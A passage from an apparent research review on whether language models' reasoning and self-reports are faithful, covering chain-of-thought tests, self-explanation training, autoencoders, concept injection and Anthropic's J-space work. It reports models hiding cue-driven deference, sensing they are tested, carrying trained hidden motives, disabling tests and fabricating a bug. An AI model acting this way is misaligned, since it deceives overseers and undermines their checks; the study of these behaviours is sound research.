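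A stricter test gives only the words to another model, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They deleted any statement of the answer from a model's reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times. An explanation of the wrong program should usually fail this test, whatever the activations of the model that wrote it contain.

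Sufficient reasoning may still have no effect on the answer, so they also measured its causal importance. They stopped the reasoning after each token, recorded the probability of the model's final answer at that point, and compared it with the probability after the complete reasoning. The average difference is close to zero if the answer was already settled when the reasoning began.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 reasoning tasks, mainly rewarding correct final answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning improved about as much. The reasoning was therefore probably unnecessary for those tasks, and the reward did not favor using it. Adding the two measures to the reward raised both and kept accuracy about the same.

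### Rewarding reasoning for affecting the answer

A reward for causal importance might lead a model to delay the decisive step, because the measure is highest when the answer becomes likely only at the end. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRoS* that deleting steps or inserting mistakes also changes the information in the reasoning. A large effect may then show only that the model noticed the change. They found that training on such measures made reasoning less informative, with less exploration and self-correction.

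Their alternative keeps every line of the reasoning but shuffles the order. The score is

F = ℓ(original) − average ℓ(shuffled),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. A high score means that the answer becomes less likely when the lines are out of order. Among correct responses to the same question, those with higher scores received more reward.

On five kinds of puzzle that were not in the training data, Gemma-3-4B reached 46.8% accuracy with this reward, compared with 41.8% when it was rewarded only for correct answers. In a separate test, its reasoning mentioned 34.0% of the hints that changed its answer, compared with 20.2% for the best other method. This is promising because the training had not rewarded the model for mentioning hints, although it still left out about two thirds of the hints that influenced it.

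The score is an imperfect measure of use. It comes from a frozen copy of the model from before training, so it measures whether the order of the lines affects that copy, not the model being trained. The score would also be low for good reasoning that works in any order, such as a list of independent facts.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain of thought mostly takes its answer from wherever the text states one, and relies less on the steps before it. If so, shuffling could reduce the answer's probability just by moving the line that states it. Hong and colleagues' multiplication test avoids this problem because they changed the partial products before the model wrote a sum.

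### Reasoning that predicts other answers

A good account of why a model gave an answer should also help a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. Hase and Potts (2026) turned this idea into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In its main version, the procedure has five steps:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion about the answer, and keep a copy of the question without the cue.
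2. Let the model answer both versions.
3. Show another language model, the simulator, the version with the cue together with the model's reasoning and answer. Ask it to predict the model's answer to the version without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning so that it states the influence of the cue correctly. Keep the new version only if the simulator then predicts the right answer.
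5. Train the model to produce reasoning that led to correct predictions and to avoid reasoning that did not.

The labels come from the model's own behaviour, so this method needs neither a probe nor a person's opinion about why the model acted as it did. Listing every cue as a cause would not work, because the simulator would then make wrong predictions whenever a cue had no effect.

Hase and Potts scored the simulator with

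G = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)).

Recall is the share of influential cues that the simulator detected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cues it mistook for influential ones. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training gpt-oss-120b raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept false alarms below 3%. G is 0.35 at 12% recall with no false alarms, and 0.92 at 87% recall with 3% false alarms.

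Across four datasets, G rose by 31 to 48 percentage points. A simulator that saw only the model's answer did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. The effect also extended to cues and datasets not in the training data. On another set of questions, Qwen3-235B's score rose by only 11 points when the researchers described the test in its instructions, compared with 36 points after training.

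In one example, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a doughnut that her husband had been saving, and suggested that it was not. Before training, the model argued that it was a minor matter and answered "No". After training, it reasoned that the act was unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to fit the user's view, and again answered "No". The model still deferred to the user, but its reasoning now said so. Hase and Potts intend this result, because their method aims only to make the reasoning reveal what the model relies on.

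The gains were much smaller for other kinds of change. When a language model altered the questions in varied ways, training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning. Training on cues did not help with these general alterations. It also worked poorly for cues against an option, such as a hidden note marking the option incorrect, where G rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option.

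A model may be unable to explain its behaviour usefully if it doesn't know what the reader will ask about. Hase and Potts tested this by adding the cue to the second question instead of the question the model was reasoning about. The model learned to describe how it would respond to a cue, but it had to guess which one, and the description was useless if the model guessed wrong. General alterations may be difficult for the same reason, because a question can change in more ways than the reasoning can cover.

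Accurate predictions do not show that the model uses its stated reason. The model may decide to defer to the user and then report this correctly, or the sentence about deferring may itself lead to the answer. A researcher could distinguish these cases by replacing that sentence with one in which the model keeps its own view, and checking whether the answer changes.

There is some evidence that training a model's report can also affect its behaviour. Hase and Potts gave extra weight to reasoning that corrected a prediction the simulator would otherwise have got wrong. In most of these cases the cue had changed the model's answer, so the model learned both to admit the influence and to give the influenced answer. With the weight they chose, cues changed the model's answers about as often as before training, but larger weights could make it follow cues more often.

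## Models trained to describe their own activations

Researchers can also train a model to answer direct questions about its activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran interpretability experiments on a language model, wrote up the results as short texts and trained a copy of the model to produce those texts. The labels therefore came from those experiments rather than from people's ideas about how the model should work.

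### Learning from the results of experiments

The original model is the target, and the copy in training is the explainer. Li and colleagues asked the explainer three kinds of question:

- What makes a feature active? They took a direction from the target's activations and fed it to the explainer in place of a word's embedding (the list of numbers that normally represents the word). If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
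- What would a patch change? The target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the output changes and what the output will be.
- What would happen without a hint? The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to predict the answer without the hint.

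The labels for patches and hints came from running the target model, and the feature labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database of automatically written descriptions.

The table shows how often the explainer's prediction was completely right for patches and hints. The "other model" is Llama-3.1-8B when the target is Qwen3-8B, and vice versa.

| Question | Target | Explained by a trained copy | Explained by the other model after training | Explained by an untrained copy |
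|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Patch | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

For features, another language model scored each description from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the Neuronpedia label. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on the same features. Copying the label of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance on four measures, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own.

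The labels are far from perfect. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that scored zero and attributed 43.5% of the failures to poor labels and about 27% to unexplained mistakes by the explainer.

### Privileged access or a similar network

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access, but for features, the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release whose activations closely resemble those of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0 on the newer model's features, slightly above the newer model's 76.2. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 on the original model's features, while the original scored 43.5. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 on Llama-3.1-8B's features, but 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the smaller model's activations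 into the larger model's.

For patches, much of the explainer's accuracy came from the text. Qwen predicted 64.0% of its own results correctly with the patched activation in its input and 59.9% without it, compared with 54.1% for Llama. More than half of Qwen's lead over Llama therefore didn't depend on the activation.

In the hint task, a copy of Qwen may work out how it would answer the question without the hint. That ability is useful, but it doesn't require inspecting how the hint affected the target. In an essay for MIT CSAIL, Belinda Li, the study's first author, sets a stricter standard for privileged access, under which the model must explain itself better than an outsider that has the same resources and can see the model's inputs and outputs. She says this rules out a model that simulates itself and observes the result, because the outsider could run the same simulation. The Llama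 explainer couldn't run Qwen, but an outsider that ran it once without the hint would get every case right, because the researchers produced the labels that way.

Training changed only the explainer, which began as a copy of the original model, so it describes the original rather than its own trained version. Li and colleagues chose this setup because they consider explaining existing models more useful.

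### Reporting preferences that nobody stated

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to report on their own decisions. They first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences by training them on choices made by 100 imaginary agents. One agent chose between condos, another between refrigerators, and so on. Each option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The agent chose the option with the higher value of

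Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ is the option's normalised score on it.

The training data contained 50 choices per agent but not the weights behind them. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights the models had learned by fitting a statistical model to new choices the models made. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

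The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50, while reports from the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because an agent was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because the researchers asked for the reports in separate conversations.

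The researchers then trained the models to give correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new agents, the correlation between reports and choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to give better reports in general, at least about preferences of this kind. It doesn't show that the model inspects its decision process as it answers. Training on choices may also have given it a separate tendency to describe those preferences correctly, and Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about this.

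### Reports and behaviour that change together

Besides agreement, Li asks for causal self-consistency, which means that changing either a model's behaviour or its report should change the other. Her example is a medical model that tends to adopt the user's suggested diagnosis. If training makes the model less deferential, it should describe itself as less deferential. If training makes it state that it ignores users' suggestions, it should begin to ignore them.

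Plunkett and colleagues changed models' choices through training and found that the models' reports changed too, which is evidence that training behaviour affects reports. They did not test whether training reports affects behaviour, but their method suggests a way to do so. When they trained the models to give correct reports, they used the intended weights as labels, even where the models had learned slightly different ones. If the models' choices then moved closer to the intended weights, this would be evidence that training the reports had affected the behaviour.

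Someone who wants reports to guide behaviour would welcome this effect, but it would make the training labels out of date. Suppose a model gives ceiling height a weight of 40, and researchers train it to report 40. The same updates might raise the weight it uses in its choices to 55. The model would still report 40, with zero training loss, but the report would be off by 15. The researchers would notice the error only if they measured the model's choices again.

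In an essay, Li suggests generating new labels during training, replacing them from time to time, or keeping the old ones and hoping that behaviour changes little. New labels are safer but take more work, since each may require another experiment on the model. They may also keep changing as training continues. Plunkett and colleagues estimated native preferences from choices that the models made before training on reports, so their results do not rule out some drift in those choices.

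In OpenAI's work on confessions (December 2025), the model gives its main answer and then writes a confession about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty and keeps this reward separate from the reward for the main answer, so admitting to cheating does not lower the reward for the answer. This avoids the incentive to stay silent that Google's accidental penalty created.

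The model deliberately confesses only after it answers, so that the confession reports its behaviour without influencing it. Training on confessions might still change later answers, because the model uses the same weights for both. The method also depends on how accurately the judge assesses honesty. If the judge misses a fault, a confession that omits it can receive as much reward as one that admits it.

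### Using a description as an instruction

Another way to test a description is to give it to the model as an instruction and see whether the model reproduces the behaviour. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with invented words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a word to Gemma-3-4B-IT's vocabulary and trained only its embedding. In one case, the training examples ended with a request for the kind of answer the new word named, followed by a single-sentence answer. After training, the word alone made the model answer in about one sentence.

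They then asked Gemma what the word meant. Its training examples had shown the behaviour but never described it. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarised Gemma's answers to twelve questions as an instruction, which the researchers used in place of the word. For both the word and the instruction, they measured how much of the difference between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples each reproduced.

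| Behaviour | New word | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% |
| Average | 92% | 83% |

The average slightly overstates how well the descriptions work, because scores above 100% count as extra success. For example, the description for wrong answers was an instruction to be unhelpful, often with a single random word or a string of characters. It produced answers that were more wrong than the examples, which raised its score without making it a more accurate description. If we cap every score at 100%, the averages are 90% for the new words and 78% for the descriptions.

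Single-word synonyms did much worse. The first synonym the model gave reproduced 25% of the difference on average. For frequent use of "like", it offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which reproduced more than 5%. The researchers had started training the word for this behavior from the embedding of "single", so the model was probably describing that starting point instead of the meaning the word acquired in training.

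A description can also cause a behaviour in a model while misleading a person or leaving them unable to tell what the behaviour is. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

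The test also does not establish that the description and the original word work in the same way inside the model, since two different instructions can both produce short answers. It still has an advantage over training on reports because the rest of the model stays unchanged, so asking for a description cannot alter the behaviour it describes.

### Rebuilding an activation from text

A natural language autoencoder tests a description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made two modified copies of a target model, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a text. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to a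 small error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

The method needs no labels for what an activation means. However, the verbaliser produced nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, which later training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. Text can give a low reconstruction error without being readable or true. The researchers kept it readable by starting with the summaries and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

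To test whether a description was related to the model's behaviour, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt activations from both versions. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activation. When they scaled this difference up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

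This is evidence that the part of the description about the rhyme corresponded to something the model used. It doesn't support the rest of the description, which included a stray phrase about wearing a white jacket.

### Why a good reconstruction is not evidence of use

The reconstruction score weights information by how much it makes activations vary, not by how much it affects the model's behaviour. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, u with a variance of 9 and v with a variance of 1, and later layers use only v. A text that conveys u exactly but omits v leaves an average squared error of 1 out of a total variance of 10, so it scores 0.9. Training would favour this text over one that conveys only v, which would score at most 0.1, even though the model uses nothing that the first text describes.

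A text can also score well by repeating the target's input. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's early layers, so if the verbaliser roughly recovers that input, the reconstructor can compute a similar activation from it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the related objection that a system for describing activations may only be rewriting nearby text.

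The same paper gives some evidence that descriptions contain more than this. It applied existing verbalisers to twelve models separately trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The hints alone may have been enough to reveal the word, but *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by subtracting the original model's activations from those of the model with the secret. This should remove much of what both models encode about the text. Descriptions of the difference still revealed the secret word for most of the models.

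Blasi Núñez and colleagues could reuse an autoencoder after the target model had received light additional training, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. A description method can therefore still work after some changes to the model, but its reconstruction score alone would not show whether its descriptions had become misleading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that developers have validated released autoencoders with the same score they used to train them.

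### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes included false claims about the input. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentioned. The general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

A false detail can even help with reconstruction. Suppose the verbaliser names the same king for every passage about his dynasty, even when the passage doesn't mention him, and the reconstructor learns to treat the name as a sign of the dynasty. The reconstruction will be accurate, but anyone who reads the verbaliser's description will believe that the passage mentioned the king.

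Researchers most want to know what the model was thinking, but claims about this are harder to check than claims about the input, which a reader can compare with the original text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the descriptions suggested Claude knew it was being tested. For real conversations, the figure was below 1%. Rewriting test inputs to be more realistic lowered the measured awareness, as one would expect if the descriptions tracked it. This shows that the measure responds to signs of a test, but not that the model acted on its suspicion.

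The descriptions can still be useful as leads. In one experiment, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Using descriptions of the model's activations, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data that had produced the motive. It succeeded in less than 3% with other tools. In another case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

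### Detecting an injected concept

The methods so far train a model, or a copy of it, to produce descriptions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked whether models could report on their own states without special training. In the main method, concept injection, Lindsey steered a model towards a known concept and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

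To find the steering direction to inject for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

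The order matters because a model steered towards "dust" may start to talk about dust and then infer from its own words that something is wrong. Lindsey also checked whether injections made the model say "yes" more often, and found that they did not on unrelated yes-or-no questions. In another variant, the model could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it could bring up the injected word without claiming an injection. It still succeeded 18% of the time.

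In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into activations from before the reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it, much like a participant in a choice blindness experiment. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, even when its explanation was false.

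Lindsey proposes four requirements for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's written output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, instead of just translating the state into words. The experiments give direct evidence for the first three requirements but only indirect evidence for the last. Lindsey suggests that a simple mechanism for detecting unusual activations might be enough to explain why the model notices an injection.

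The effect also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported only 0.3% of injections into its earlier context. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6%. Under the ordinary prompt, signs of detection appeared in the model's middle layers but weakened in the final ones. So a model's denial may not show that the information is missing.

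### Input cues and general anomalies

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that much of the evidence for introspection has simpler explanations. They first examine experiments in which Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's activations, showed the model some sentences with their labels, and asked it to predict the label of a new one. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the word embeddings alone, without any later activations, which matched or exceeded the model's accuracy. When they chose a direction in the activations that had no clear relation to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

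The same problem appeared in a test of whether models could report a conflict between what they knew and what a prompt told them. Llama-3-70B had predicted its own internal labels with accuracies of 0.46 and 0.54 on two versions of the test. Classifiers given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 0.50 and 0.55. This is a strong objection to both experiments, because a model's success gives no evidence of privileged access if a classifier can predict the labels equally well from the input.

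Concept injection avoids this objection, because nothing in the input reveals which concept the researcher has injected. But a model that notices an injection may only be detecting that something is unusual. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they did not edit its activations directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported injections in these trials too.

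That result is not decisive by itself. The model could answer only that there was an injection or that there was none, and an instruction to be obsessed with a concept does push its internal state towards that concept, so reporting an injection might have been the closer of two inaccurate answers. The researchers got a more convincing result when they added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly reported an injection, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which also detected injections when it had two options, failed with three.

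Singh and colleagues did not have access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested, so a stronger model might pass their tests. They also accept that a model could monitor its own state without knowing what caused it. They conclude that detecting injections does not establish introspection, but they do not claim that models lack it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large would pass the original detection test without representing anything about the model's thoughts.

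A model needs more than this rule to name the injected concept correctly, but a correct name doesn't settle the question either. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts, the names the model gave carried 1.05 bits of information about which one it was, up from 0.61 bits without the encouraging document. Perfect identification would require 3.17 bits. They argue that the increase rules out generic noise, which is reasonable because noise would not make the right concept more likely. But injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to talk about it, so once the model has reported that something is unusual, ordinary steering may produce the right name.

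## Representations a model can report, and training on its reflections

Concept injection can show that a model names a pattern somebody has added to its activations, but not which of its own patterns it can put into words, or whether it uses those patterns for anything else. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in Anthropic's Claude models. They identified the patterns that make a model likely to say particular words and tested whether the model also uses them for reasoning it does not write down. They then tried to change these patterns through training.

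### Linking activations to words

A language model's final step turns its last layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, an older method, applies this step directly to an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead estimates what those layers do on average. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. Gurnee and colleagues calculated Jacobians for a thousand text samples and averaged them:

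J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's list at the same token or a later one. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and then applying the final step gives a ranked list of words. The method also gives every token its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector.

Averaging the Jacobian over contexts separates what a direction means from what it leads to in one context. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten contexts. In one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 3. A Jacobian from that context alone would label the direction "eight". Over all ten contexts, the averages are 1 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight", so the J-lens labels the direction "spider".

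J-lens vectors outnumber the dimensions in the activations, so a large enough combination of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, can produce when added together with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such combination, and these parts accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in activations. The researchers concentrated on the middle layers because the word lists were mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers and, from about 92% of the way through, mainly showed the token the model was about to write. The lists also cover only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black".

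### Reports and unwritten reasoning

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens ranked "Soccer" highly. When they swapped the strengths of the "soccer" and "rugby" vectors and left the rest of the activations unchanged, Claude answered "Rugby". This result is partly built into the method, which selects directions that make the model say certain words.

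The tests of reasoning are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

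A swap could also succeed because the "spider" vector already contains some of "eight". If so, swapping "spider" should work at the same depth as swapping "eight" directly. But swapping "spider" took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with everything outside it. They found a direction for each concept by averaging activations over prompts that involved the concept, without using the J-lens. They then split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the direction's variance in the naming task and roughly 10–15% in the reasoning task.

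| What the researchers swapped | Naming task: new item among the top five outputs | Reasoning task: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the separate direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Most of what the model encodes about a concept therefore lies outside the J-space, but that part has little effect on these tasks. The last row shows that even this small effect came mainly from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

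A model can also use one vector to answer several kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. Across 16 kinds of question, however, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words never worked. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its vectors for them differ from those the J-lens finds.

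### Information in the J-space that the model does not use

A word can be in the J-space without affecting the model's current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in all these tasks.

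In another test, Claude continued a text with line breaks in the right places, which requires some measure of line length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear there, and changing the forties to the sixties changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. The same change did not move the line breaks.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. The most extensive version of this edit reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a text was positive. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the written steps held some of the information that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

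### Calling up a concept on request

The researchers tested whether Claude can control the J-space by asking it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the J-space while Claude copied the sentence correctly. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

The evidence for deliberate control is weaker than these examples suggest. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space in most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling Claude not to think about the concept had almost the same effect as only mentioning it. Telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence well below that level. This is better evidence of control, because priming by the word would increase the concept's presence.

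Instructions also affected the J-space much more than the rest of the activations. When Claude read JavaScript code with an instruction to imagine the code was Python, "python" became much stronger in the J-space. The instruction hardly changed the output of a Python probe whose J-space part the researchers had removed, but real Python code did change it. Tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters gave similar results.

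### Is the J-space a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes run in parallel and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. Anthropic invited outside researchers to assess the comparison and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

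The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, found the parallel strong but wanted more evidence of limited capacity and of all-or-nothing entry. Further experiments provided some. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at a time, counting all the relevant layers. When the researchers blended two country names in the input, the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network the activations settled on one country or the other.

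Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that Claude has a set of representations it can report and use flexibly. They are less sure that these form a single system with shared rules for what information enters and where it goes. The J-lens selects directions that strongly affect later output, so its vectors may all have wide influence without sharing any mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues did find attention components that preferentially copy J-space content between tokens, but they don't know what determines which information enters the J-space.

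Erik Hoel's criticism in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* goes further. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he argues that the workspace comparison keeps few of the theory's requirements beyond those that naturally accompany the ability to report. Hoel also points out that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests, though, J-lens swaps changed answers substantially more often than logit-lens swaps did. A model's ability to say "spider" also does not by itself imply that changing its representation of "spider" will change its answer about the number of legs. So the reasoning results hold whether or not "workspace" is the right name.

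Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues partly replicated the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, averaging the Jacobian over 25 text samples. Swaps had a weak effect on reports, instructions gave moderate control, and results were good for words that the model represents across languages. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or the model's weaker abilities.

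On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer always worked better. We would expect this if the vector for France simply contained some of the vector for Paris. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy to require two real steps. He still finds the evidence from Claude convincing, especially the arithmetic, where the intermediate results appeared in the right order and edits by another method took effect at the same depths. But the evidence for two-step recall so far comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

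### Training on reflections that the model never writes

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something different could change its reasoning even when it says nothing. Gurnee and colleagues tested this idea with counterfactual reflection training, which they applied to Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They took ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let the model begin each one and stopped it at a random turn. In some cases it had already done something undesirable, in others it was in a position to, and the rest were random.
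2. They added a question from the user, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the original model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection of two to four paragraphs about the task in hand.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. The loss covered only the reflection, so the model received no direct training on how to carry out the task.

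In one example, the model had disabled part of a program to stop a test from failing, and the reflection described this as deceptive. In another, the model had found a failing check but had not yet acted, and the reflection questioned the temptation to delete the check.

The later tests contained no reflection question, and the model wrote no reflections. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. The model wrote a short progress summary, and another language model scored it from 0 (admitted the fabrication) to 1 (presented the bug as real). The other test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, for example by exaggerating a client's legal risk to increase fees. The model scored 0 if it refused and told the user, 1 if it promoted the hidden aim, and 0.5 if it did neither.

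After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared in the J-space more often while the model read the test prompts. To see whether these representations mattered, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for the ethical and reflective words that had increased most, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

| Average dishonesty score | Original model | Trained model | Original, vectors removed | Trained, vectors removed |
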